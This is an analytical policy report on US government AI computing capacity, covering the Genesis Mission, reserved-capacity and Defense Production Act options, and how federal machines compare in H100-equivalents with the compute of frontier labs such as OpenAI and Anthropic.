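Los Alamos has also tried a different arrangement, in which an AI lab's model runs on a government computer. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its finished reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia nuclear-weapons laboratories.

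Installing an OpenAI frontier model on a laboratory's own machine lets scientists use it with their most sensitive data without sending the data to a commercial cloud. It also gives the laboratory some protection in a dispute, because OpenAI might be unable to switch the model off, just as Anthropic was unable to switch off the military's copies of Claude. But an installed model becomes outdated quickly, and only OpenAI can supply the next one.

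A national project that merged the labs would move chips to whoever is training the best model. The Venado arrangement does not serve that goal, because government chips there run a model that OpenAI has already trained, and OpenAI gains no training capacity. The arrangement also puts valuable model weights at one more site, although a nuclear-weapons laboratory is probably better guarded than most data centers.

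When OpenAI signed the memorandum in December 2025, a spokesperson similarly told FedScoop that the company wanted more researchers to use frontier models "alongside their existing tools". Teams funded by the department also get models from industry partners through the platform. None of the known arrangements gives these teams a part in designing or training an AI lab's next frontier model.

### Gil's first year

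In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil described his vision of an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

The complaint is understandable because the department announced $320 million for AI projects less than three weeks after Trump signed an order that provided no money, so those awards must have come from funds it already had. That doesn't prove anyone lost a grant, since the department had paid for AI research before and some of the $320 million may have been meant for it all along. Settling the matter would require comparing what each field of research received before and after the order. Moving money from an older AI program to Genesis would be harmless, but taking it from another field, such as particle physics, would support the critics.

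Gil's denial doesn't address some broader criticism. Critics told Axios in June that the administration's ambitions for science were hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff in the White House science office under President Biden, similarly told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio and not a substitute for the work of other agencies. An AI system trained on scientific data will eventually need new data, and much of that comes from the ordinary research now facing cuts.

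Gil agrees that the program needs more, and told Axios that it would last only if Congress spent more on research and passed a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission permanent. A later president could cancel the current order with a signature. Tech Policy Press reports that Gil has also been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing. This suggests that he doesn't think company credits and shared machines are enough, even for science.

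### Training frontier models or using them

Almost everything in the Genesis Mission so far applies AI to science. The order calls for computers that can support large-scale training, but the models it describes are "scientific foundation models" and models for particular fields. The projects fit that description. A team that trains a model on RNA structures or fusion experiments may need a lot of computing by academic standards, but it isn't trying to build a general system that can take over AI research.

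The companies contribute credits and model access, which spread the industry's computing among hundreds of research teams, each with its own problem. A merger would instead gather computing from many users and concentrate it on a few very large jobs. The Energy Secretary can set priorities for the department's own machines, but the order grants no authority over how OpenAI or Google uses the chips it keeps.

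Security is another obstacle. Lux has the department's "Moderate" controls, the same level as Frontier. They allow export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans a stricter version that would cover controlled weapons technology and medical records. This is enough for most science, but it offers much less protection than the isolated, heavily guarded site that the Harrises of Gladstone AI want for the most dangerous models.

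Solstice, a single machine with 100,000 recent chips, could change this assessment. It could handle much larger training runs than anything else in the program, and the order's wording would allow the department to use it for them. The department would still need a frontier lab's researchers and methods, and the lab would need a reason to share them. The department would also have to be willing to turn other scientists away for months. Nothing it has announced suggests such a plan. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* says the department will open parts of the platform to qualified researchers and companies, which would divide the machines among more users.

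The national laboratories' data may be more useful to frontier AI labs than their chips. Frontier labs have already trained on most of the easily available internet data, and they can't easily produce decades of results from particle accelerators, reactors and materials experiments. If the department's sharing agreements let a company train its general models on such data, the Genesis Mission could improve frontier AI without lending any chips. Each AI lab would still train its own model, and the ownership rules would determine whether the government got access to what the lab learned.

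## Computing capacity reserved for the government

In the Genesis Mission, companies choose how much computing to offer, and scientists can usually wait for it. In a war or a major cyberattack, the government might need tens of thousands of chips within days, and their owners would already have rented most of them to other customers. A reserved-capacity agreement settles in advance who must give up chips and what the government pays.

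### Four ways to get the chips

Suppose an agency thinks it may need 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and that one chip rents for $3 an hour. (The price is only an illustration, since real prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract.)

The agency could buy computing on demand and pay for the hours it uses. A customer who wants eight chips can often get them in minutes, but no provider keeps 20,000 idle for a customer who hasn't reserved them. An emergency that increased the government's demand for computing might well increase everyone else's too.

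Renting dedicated machines solves that problem at a high price. Providers give discounts for long commitments, but the customer pays for every hour, even when the chips are idle. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 this way, which makes sense for a company that can keep it busy.

Under a standby option, the agency pays a yearly fee. The provider keeps renting the chips to other customers but promises to hand over a set number within an agreed notice period. Without such an agreement, the government can use the Defense Production Act to put its order ahead of other customers' orders.

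| Method | Cost in a quiet year | Cost of a 90-day emergency | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | Nothing | $130 million | Minutes for a few chips, no guarantee for many |
| Dedicated rental, at a third off | $350 million | Nothing more | Immediate, but months to set up |
| Standby option | A fee | $130 million | Hours or days, as agreed |
| Priority order | Nothing | $130 million | Hours to weeks, if the provider doesn't fight it |

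### The emergency clause in the AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's list of AI policies from July 2025, proposed something like a standby option. It recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure. These would give the department priority access to computing in a national emergency, so that it could make full use of AI in a major conflict. The plan didn't specify a number of chips.

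It is unclear whether the department has signed such an agreement. It might prefer to keep one secret, because the terms would show an adversary how much computing power American forces expected to need.

"Priority access" could also mean very little. If it only puts the department at the head of the queue, and every chip is on a one-year lease, the department could wait months for a chip. A useful agreement would let the provider interrupt other customers, and would state how many chips the department gets, at what notice and for how long.

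The contract should also define the trigger carefully, because dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time. Many were declared years ago as the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, and no provider would want to hand over a fifth of its machines because of one of those.

### The Pentagon's cloud contracts

The military buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that the Defense Department awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. The department can spend up to $9 billion under the contract but has committed to spending very little of that. The contract sets the terms, and military offices order what they want from any of the four companies.

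The military has ordered far less than the contract's ceiling. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) puts total orders so far at about $1 billion, including $564 million from Amazon and $291 million from Microsoft. That is roughly $270 million a year for everything the military buys through the contract, and much of it presumably pays for storage and ordinary software.

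In September 2026 the department asked for bids on a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over as many as ten years. A companion contract, partly for smaller providers, should follow in 2027. The main contract covers work up to top secret and is open to customers across the federal government. GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ* lists seven tasks for the winners, from cybersecurity to moving data between clouds. None of them is to hold a block of AI chips for emergencies. One task covers "availability and resiliency", but that normally means keeping a service running when equipment fails. The task doesn't oblige a provider to take machines away from other customers.

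The successor could still include a reserve. Negotiating terms and getting security approval are slow, but the winners will already have done much of both, so adding a standby order might take only a few extra pages and some money.

The stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, 2026, bars the Defense Department from using that money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A new compute reserve would probably count as such a project.

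### Amazon's classified data centers

Amazon is building capacity that only the government and its contractors are likely to use. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal agencies. The program would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of data centers to its government clouds, including those for secret and top secret work, with construction starting in 2026.

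In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia announced "AI factories" for the government with 100,000 Nvidia chips. They will handle work at Impact Level 6 and above, which covers secret data and beyond (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). Amazon also plans to install 2 million more Nvidia chips worldwide in 2027 and 2028, 20 times as many as in the federal plan. It isn't clear whether the factories are part of the $50 billion program, but they would fit easily within it, since 100,000 such chips need roughly 200 to 300 megawatts.

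The factories come close to reserved capacity, even if no contract uses the term. A data center for secret work has to be kept apart from the commercial cloud, so Amazon can't rent its spare chips to commercial customers. In a crisis, the government will have to choose only among agencies and defense contractors, which it can do much more easily than it can displace a commercial customer such as a bank.

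But Amazon has to earn its money back from a small group of customers. In June it opened a Secret Cloud for industry's classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Both look like ways to find more users. Unless the government commits to buying a set amount of capacity, Amazon can build more slowly than planned or put the next chips in a commercial data center.

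### What the government could ask for its land

The federal government also controls things that data center builders want, such as land, permits and help with power. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory, for private AI data centers. In principle, the government could take part of the rent as computing time. A 5% share of a five-gigawatt site would be 250 megawatts, enough to power roughly as many chips as Amazon and Nvidia plan for their federal factories.

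Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would instead ask companies to protect their models against the best foreign hackers. His *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, published by rebuilding.tech, proposes regions where the government would speed up construction of computing clusters of at least five gigawatts, partly on federal land, for companies that agree to this. Like the Harrises of Gladstone AI, Fist thinks competition keeps labs from paying for such security on their own.

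If the government can get only one concession for its land, security is probably a better choice than reserved computing time. The government can buy computing time from any willing provider, but it can't easily make a site secure later.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the only one of the four methods that doesn't need the provider's consent. Under Title I, an agency marks its order with a rating, and the company has to accept it. The company must also put the rated order ahead of lower-rated or unrated work, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone.

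The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the conditions. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government couldn't otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that AI chips probably pass this test. Dodge wanted the government to make chipmakers fill its orders first so that it could build its own cloud. That would take a long time because new chips also need a building and a power supply. Title I covers services as well as goods, so the government could instead order computing capacity from an existing cloud provider. This would be much quicker because the machines are already running.

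If the Pentagon sent Microsoft a rated order for the use of 20,000 chips for 90 days, Microsoft would have to accept it at its normal price and displace unrated customers if it couldn't otherwise deliver on time. The Commerce Department's rules usually give a supplier some days to reply, but in an emergency an agency can demand an answer within hours. The displaced customers would be unlikely to recover damages, because the Defense Production Act protects companies that break other contracts to obey it. That protection is one of the few provisions that don't expire with the rest of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

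Officials can go further and require a company to set capacity aside for government orders that haven't arrived yet, which would create a compute reserve without the company's agreement. But officials have rarely used such powers since the Cold War, and a cloud provider would very likely challenge the requirement in court.

The rules treat companies that rent out chips differently from companies that use their own. A supplier may refuse a rated order for something it makes or buys only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it has to accept orders only up to the amount or share it sold. Meta could therefore have grounds to refuse orders for the machines that run Instagram, and Google for the ones it keeps for Gemini. Priority orders would threaten OpenAI and Anthropic most, since they mainly rent chips from others.

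A company that holds a rated order must also use the rating with its own suppliers to get what it needs to fill the order. So if the Pentagon gave one lab a rated contract for a military model, that lab could in principle claim chips from Amazon or Microsoft ahead of its rivals. This may be the closest present law comes to the transfer of computing power in *AI 2027*, and the labs would stay separate companies. The rivals would surely object that training a general-purpose model isn't the same as filling a defense order. Whether that objection succeeded would depend largely on how the contract described the work.

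A priority order doesn't transfer ownership. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. The plan in *AI 2027* to seize the trailing companies' data centers would therefore need another law, or a very broad reading of this one. The version of the story in which the owners agree to sell has a stronger legal basis.

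The government also has to pay for the capacity it reserves. It could buy chips outright under Title III of the Act, which covers purchases and loans. Purchases above $50 million normally need Congress's approval, although Dodge notes that presidents often waive such limits. Congress gave the Act's fund $588 million for fiscal 2024, which would buy about 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each but would not also cover a building to house them. The Defense Department has requested far more for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion, but the biggest items the Congressional Research Service mentions are chemicals, critical materials and munitions.

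As of early December 2026, most of the Act is due to expire on December 11. It would have expired on September 30, but a stopgap law extended it. That law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so Congress may well grant another extension. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the last 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and the other in October and November 2025. A standby contract would remain in force during a lapse, which is a good reason to have one even if the government could usually get the same chips by order under the Act.

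The Defense Production Act seems unlikely to lapse for long while the president is relying on it. In June, Trump used the part of the Act that covers voluntary agreements with industry for munitions (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026). In October, he used the Act again to boost oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

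In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Dozens of national emergencies are already in force and the president can declare more, so this limit would probably do little to stop a determined president.

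### Airliners and supercomputers

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, is the best-known agreement of this kind. Airlines pledge aircraft that the military can call up in stages, from a regional crisis to full national mobilization. Until then, they keep flying the planes for their own customers. After a call-up, they have a day or two to make the planes available, and they supply the crews and get paid for the flights. In return for the pledge, they get access to the government's peacetime passenger and cargo business, and an airline that pledges more can get a larger share.

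The military has called up the fleet three times: for the Gulf War in 1990, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in August 2021, when it used 18 aircraft from six airlines. Airlines accept the arrangement because call-ups are rare and the peacetime business is steady.

Cloud companies would be harder to attract in the same way. The roughly $1 billion that four of them have earned from the Pentagon's cloud contract since 2022 is about 0.15% of what America's biggest technology companies will spend on data centers in 2026 alone. They would like more government business, but not enough to displace their best customers. An airliner can also carry troops with little modification, whereas a commercial data center can't take secret work until the government has approved the site and the people who run it, which would have to happen before the emergency.

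The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium operated without contracts of this kind. The White House, the Energy Department, IBM and others set it up in about a week in March 2020, and it grew to about 40 members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, national laboratories and universities. Scientists applied through a single website, experts reviewed the proposals, and the organizers matched each approved project with a suitable machine. More than 100 projects received free computing time.

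The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is an encouraging example of pooling computing power, but it was an easy case. The members' machines contained around 50,000 GPUs in total, and the projects used only part of that. Most of the work was separate scientific studies that could run on different machines. The members also all wanted the pandemic to end, and no company gave a competitor an advantage by helping.

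In October 2021 a White House subcommittee published *National Strategic Computing Reserve: A Blueprint*, which was meant to keep the country from having to improvise again in an emergency. It proposed a permanent program office and agreements signed in advance with providers of computing, data and expertise, which could save days at the start of an emergency. The plan was more about organizing help than owning or leasing chips, and someone would still have to compensate a provider whose machines were full.

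### What a standby agreement would cost

A provider with 100,000 H100s might promise to give the government 20,000 of them at 48 hours' notice for up to 90 days. Using all 20,000 for the full 90 days would amount to 43.2 million chip-hours.

In the easy case, 5,000 of the provider's chips are idle and another 15,000 are doing interruptible work for customers who pay half price and accept being cut off at any time. The government takes those 20,000 at the full $3 an hour. The provider earns about $80 million more than it would have without the emergency, so the yearly fee has to cover only paperwork, security approvals and an occasional drill.

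Now suppose that all 100,000 chips are on firm contracts at $3 an hour. The government's payments replace the lost rent exactly. But the displaced customers had planned to use those chips for work such as a training run or a product launch. Suppose they lose $6 for every missing chip-hour, on top of the rent they no longer pay. If the provider has to make up that loss, a 90-day call costs it $259 million.

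The fee then works like an insurance premium. Three calls on the airline fleet in about 75 years is one every 25 years, or a 4% chance in any year:

Yearly fee = 0.04 × 20,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $6 = about $10 million

That is about 2% of the $526 million it would cost to rent the chips all year without a discount. The provider could use the money to give a 2% discount to customers who agree to give way when the government needs the chips. Many would want a larger discount to take that risk. At 10%, the fee would be about $53 million, still only a tenth of the cost of renting chips that would mostly sit idle.

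A priority order gets the government the same chips without a fee, but the displaced customers bear the $259 million loss, and the Act makes it very hard for them to recover anything from the provider. Much of the order's cost therefore doesn't appear in the federal budget.

Standby capacity makes sense only if emergencies are rare and short. A national AI project would need chips every day for years, so the government should rent them at the long-term discount instead. Standby capacity is better suited to running existing models at short notice, for example to find and fix software flaws during a cyberattack, than to the months of experiments and training that go into a new model.

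If the government claimed enough of the cloud providers' capacity, it could take chips from the labs whose models it wanted to use. A sensible agreement would either exempt the labs' most important work or let the labs run the government's jobs on the chips they already rent.

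## How the amounts compare with what the leading labs use

Officials state the size of their AI agreements in dollars, megawatts, numbers of chips or calculations per second. Comparing these amounts with a frontier lab's computing power requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the most useful because Epoch AI has estimated how many H100-equivalents the labs use.

### What the labs had at the end of 2025

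Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some weren't running yet. About 16 million were in use if a chip takes three months to go from sale to service, or 12 million if it takes six.

In September Epoch AI published newer estimates for the five best-equipped labs:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
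|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI division | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If only 12 million were running, the five labs' chips would make up 51% of the total. So they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but that depends on how quickly data centers install new chips.

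OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable because the company disclosed that its data centers used 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI rented the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and network. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but can do 2.53 times as many calculations. This gives roughly 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

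A second method is to divide the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by likely rental prices. This gives 1.64 million, which is close to the first estimate. The biggest risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI had only a little over a million. Epoch AI gives that about a 10% chance.

The other estimates are less reliable. Anthropic's is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate a rival's capacity. But a single Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate can't be much too high. Outsiders have to guess how Google and Meta each divide their chips between their AI lab and everything else.

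An H100-equivalent also measures only arithmetic, but running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how good older machines are for inference.

The labs have also grown a lot since 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so that capacity would provide about four times the computing power of a year earlier, or roughly 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

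Anthropic's accounts show similar growth. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of that revenue, or about $9.9 billion in three months. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

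### The government's machines

The Department of Energy reports 230 megawatts for its supercomputers, which is 12% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and about 4% of what forecasters expected OpenAI to have a year later. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power, 230 megawatts would be about 210,000 H100-equivalents. This probably overstates the AI computing power of the machines already running, because the department bought many of them for physics simulations, which use 64-bit numbers, and older chips do less AI work per watt.

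The department's other figure, more than 4 zettaFLOPs, leads to a very different estimate. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so 4 zettaFLOPs would equal about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But for that to be true, the department would have to get nearly ten times as much computing from each megawatt as OpenAI does, which isn't believable for a collection that includes several older machines.

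The figure is high partly because it counts low-precision calculations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a chip's rated speed usually doubles when it handles numbers with half as many bits. If the department used 4-bit ratings, its total is twice what an 8-bit count would give. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" ratings, which double the number again by assuming the chip can skip half the work. Epoch AI doesn't count that gain. Correcting for both would leave 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than twice as much computing per megawatt as OpenAI has.

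Undelivered machines probably account for some of the rest, especially Solstice, which will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. But if those chips are like the GB200, Solstice alone would use about 210 megawatts, leaving almost no power for the department's other supercomputers. So either the department expects much more efficient chips, or its two figures cover different sets of machines. The department doesn't list the machines or state the exact precision, so the power figure is safer to use.

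The table below puts the main arrangements on the same scale. It assumes that Solstice and the data centers that Amazon and Nvidia are planning for federal agencies use chips like the GB200. Newer chips would raise their totals.

| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total, end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's total, end of 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Genesis Mission's half of Lux | 5,000–10,000 | 0.3–0.6% | 0.1% |
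| Energy Department supercomputers, by power | 210,000 | 12% | 3% |
| Solstice | 250,000 | 15% | 4% |
| Amazon and Nvidia's federal "AI factories" | 250,000 | 15% | 4% |
| Amazon's whole 1.3-gigawatt federal program | 1.2 million | 69% | 17% |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Only the first is entirely in service. Solstice would be slightly smaller than Colossus 1, the data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The industry also adds chips faster than any national laboratory can. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, or eight times Solstice's computing power, in the third quarter of 2026.

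Amazon's program is the only one on the scale of a frontier lab. If Amazon finished it and one project could use all of it, the government would have most of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But Amazon is building it for many agencies and contractors, and the labs' computing power will have grown several times over before the program is complete.

### The government's money

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. At that rate, the $800 million combined ceiling of the four Pentagon prototype contracts would cover about six days, and the $8 million that the department initially committed would cover less than an hour and a half.

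The $2.4 billion that companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission compares better, at 17 or 18 days of OpenAI's computing. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts the whole pledge as machine time at the prices OpenAI pays. Some of the pledge is software, and the credits may be valued at list price.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel (2026), who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. At that price, the $2.4 billion pledged would rent 160 to 240 megawatts for one year. If the companies spread their pledges over three years, as Microsoft is doing with its credits, scientists would get 50 to 80 megawatts at a time, or about 1% of the power that OpenAI expects to be using. That amount may shrink, because a credit worth a fixed number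 of dollars buys less as rental prices rise, and by May they had risen about 30% in 2026.

Amazon's federal program, the largest private commitment to government AI computing in the country, will cost up to $50 billion over several years, about as much as OpenAI's compute for 2026 alone. The two sums aren't quite comparable, because Amazon will own data centers that last for years, while OpenAI mostly rents its compute.

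### How much time a merger would save

A merger would give one lab more compute at once, and that lab would have reached the same amount later by growing. The time saved depends on how much bigger the merger makes the lab and how fast it was growing anyway:

Years saved = ln(size after ÷ size before) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

In *AI 2027*, the merger takes the leading lab from 20% of the world's compute to 50%, a factor of 2.5. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate the merger would save ln 2.5 ÷ ln 4 = 0.66 years, or about eight months. The same calculation for other mergers gives:

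| Merger | Increase for the largest lab | Time saved at 4× growth | Time saved at 3× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.7× | 5 months | 6 months |
| The merger in *AI 2027* | 2.5× | 8 months | 10 months |
| All five labs, end of 2025 | 3.5× | 11 months | 14 months |
| Berg and Ho's full consolidation | 4–5× | 12–14 months | 15–18 months |

The last row agrees with the year or so that Berg and Ho estimated.

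If the Energy Department gave OpenAI all its supercomputers, OpenAI would be about eight days ahead of its expected growth in computing power at the end of 2026. Adding Amazon's entire federal program, if it were finished by then, would increase the lead to about seven weeks. No one has proposed either transfer, and seven weeks is the most that the known arrangements could contribute to a frontier lab. The realistic contribution is close to zero because the machines are needed for other work.

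The eight-month figure in *AI 2027* is how much sooner the merged lab reaches a given amount of compute. The advantage can last much longer than eight months. If the merged lab and a Chinese rival keep growing at the same pace, the merged lab will always have 2.5 times as much compute as it would have had without the merger.

A merger also saves more time when growth is slower. If a lab's compute only doubled each year, the same merger would save 16 months. Epoch AI expects growth at the top labs to slow within a few years, because they have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips and can't do that forever. Once their share can't rise further, growing fourfold a year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Buying a rival would then be one of the few quick ways to get more chips.

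But some of the chips gained in a merger would still be needed to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users. Suppose the leading lab in *AI 2027* did the same, leaving it 10% of the world's compute for research, and the merger brought in another 30%. If only a third of the new chips could move to research, the lab's research compute would double to 20% of the world's total, and the merger would save six months instead of eight.

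OpenAI could also double its research compute without a merger if it stopped serving customers. That would save the same six months, but customer revenue pays for the chips. Anthropic's customers brought in $17 billion in one quarter, and a government that wanted to use those chips for research would have to replace that revenue.

The calculation equates compute with progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to better algorithms. If that's right, eight months' growth in compute is worth only about two or three months of overall progress by itself. The true gain would be larger, because finding better algorithms also takes compute. The merged labs might also learn a lot from each other's methods, or lose several months to reorganizing.

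### Concentration without a merger

At the end of 2025, merging the five labs would not have reached the 50% in *AI 2027*. Half of 16 million is 8 million, and the labs together had about 6.1 million. The remaining 1.9 million, more than OpenAI's entire supply, would have had to come from cloud providers' other customers or from businesses like Google's and Meta's advertising. The country had enough chips, since about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. But Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total, so the government would have negotiated mostly with them.

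The labs may reach these amounts on their own. Dean expected the leading lab's share of AI computing power to grow by half each year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later. That growth would have put the share at about 7.5% at the end of 2025, but OpenAI had around 11%.

Patel says about a third of the new compute in 2026 is going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the world's total triples this year, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, the two companies' share would rise from 18% to about 28%. Patel expects them to control most of the world's compute by 2028, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other companies. If so, merging those two companies would be enough to reach 50%.

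Patel sells research on the industry, and this forecast assumes that investors keep paying. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But Anthropic also went back to losing money in the third quarter. If Patel is right, though, a merger would add less than it does in *AI 2027*, because combining two labs of equal size only doubles the compute of each, and the market will already have done much of the pooling. The government's own machines and contracts would also matter even less.

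### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Berg and Ho also estimated, in July 2025, what a national project could do with new money. They used Apollo's peak share of the economy, 0.8%, which comes to $244 billion a year. That was close to what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. They added the chips in the country to the ones it would buy by the end of 2027 and got about 27 million H100-equivalents.

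If the project used all of these chips for one training run lasting 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed, the run could perform around 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. That is about 10,000 times the amount used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run at the time of the forecast. Berg and Ho thought the project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. They also warned that a jump of this size might take longer in practice, because labs normally test their methods on a series of smaller runs first.

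They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, which looks too low. Their calculation seems to assume that a chip working at 40% of its rated speed uses only 40% of its maximum power, but chips in a long training run use much more than that. Without this assumption, the estimate is about 18 gigawatts. Dean's 2027 figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent gives 15 gigawatts. Either amount would be much harder to supply at one site than 7.4 gigawatts, though a project could spread the work over several sites if the software allowed it.

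Dean expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and sales up to the end of 2025 were slightly ahead of that forecast. The project's 27 million would be about a quarter of that total, not much more than the 20% Dean expected the leading lab to have without government help.

The amount of money is no longer unusual either. America's biggest technology companies are spending almost three times the Apollo figure on data centers in 2026, going by the total from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' total capital spending will be $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. If OpenAI triples its compute budget again, it will spend $150 billion in 2027, more than half of what Apollo's share of the economy would provide.

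## Whether scattered machines can work as one

At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped labs together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, spread across many sites. One of the largest sites, Amazon's Indiana campus, held about 8% of them. If a training run had to fit on one campus, merging the five labs would not let them train a bigger model than the lab with the best campus could already train alone.

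A training run doesn't have to fit on one campus, and much of a lab's work isn't training. Chips spread across several sites are therefore more useful together than the largest site alone. They are less useful than the same number of chips at one site, by an amount that depends on the work.

### Why the chips have to exchange updates

The hardest job to divide is pretraining. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread each copy of it over many chips. Some chips hold different layers of the model, and others share the arithmetic within a layer. They pass partial results back and forth many times in every training step, so they need to be close together. To use more chips, the lab trains many copies at once, and each step goes like this:

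1. Each copy processes its own share of a large batch of text.
2. The chips compare its predictions with the real text and calculate a gradient, which gives the change that would improve each weight.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, so the copies are identical again.

If the copies of the model didn't exchange updates, they would diverge, and the lab would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one. If each copy stays inside one building, only these updates have to travel between sites.

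According to *Agora* (2026), this method normally relies on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that one operator owns. A pool of several companies' machines may have none of these.

The amount of data is easy to work out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that its training took about 235,000 updates. Suppose each weight's gradient takes up 32 bits and has to make two trips, one to add up the gradients and one to send the total back:

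Data per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits = 43 trillion bits

| Link between sites | Time per exchange | Time for all 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload, 60 megabits a second | 8 days | 5,300 years |
| Business internet, 10 gigabits a second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| One large data center switch, 51.2 terabits a second | 0.8 seconds | 2.3 days |
| Microsoft's private AI network, 400 terabits a second | 0.1 seconds | 7 hours |

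How much these times matter depends on how long the chips spend calculating. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step on Meta's largest cluster takes about 20 seconds. At that pace, 235,000 updates would take 54 days. The two fastest links would add very little to that, but over business internet the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

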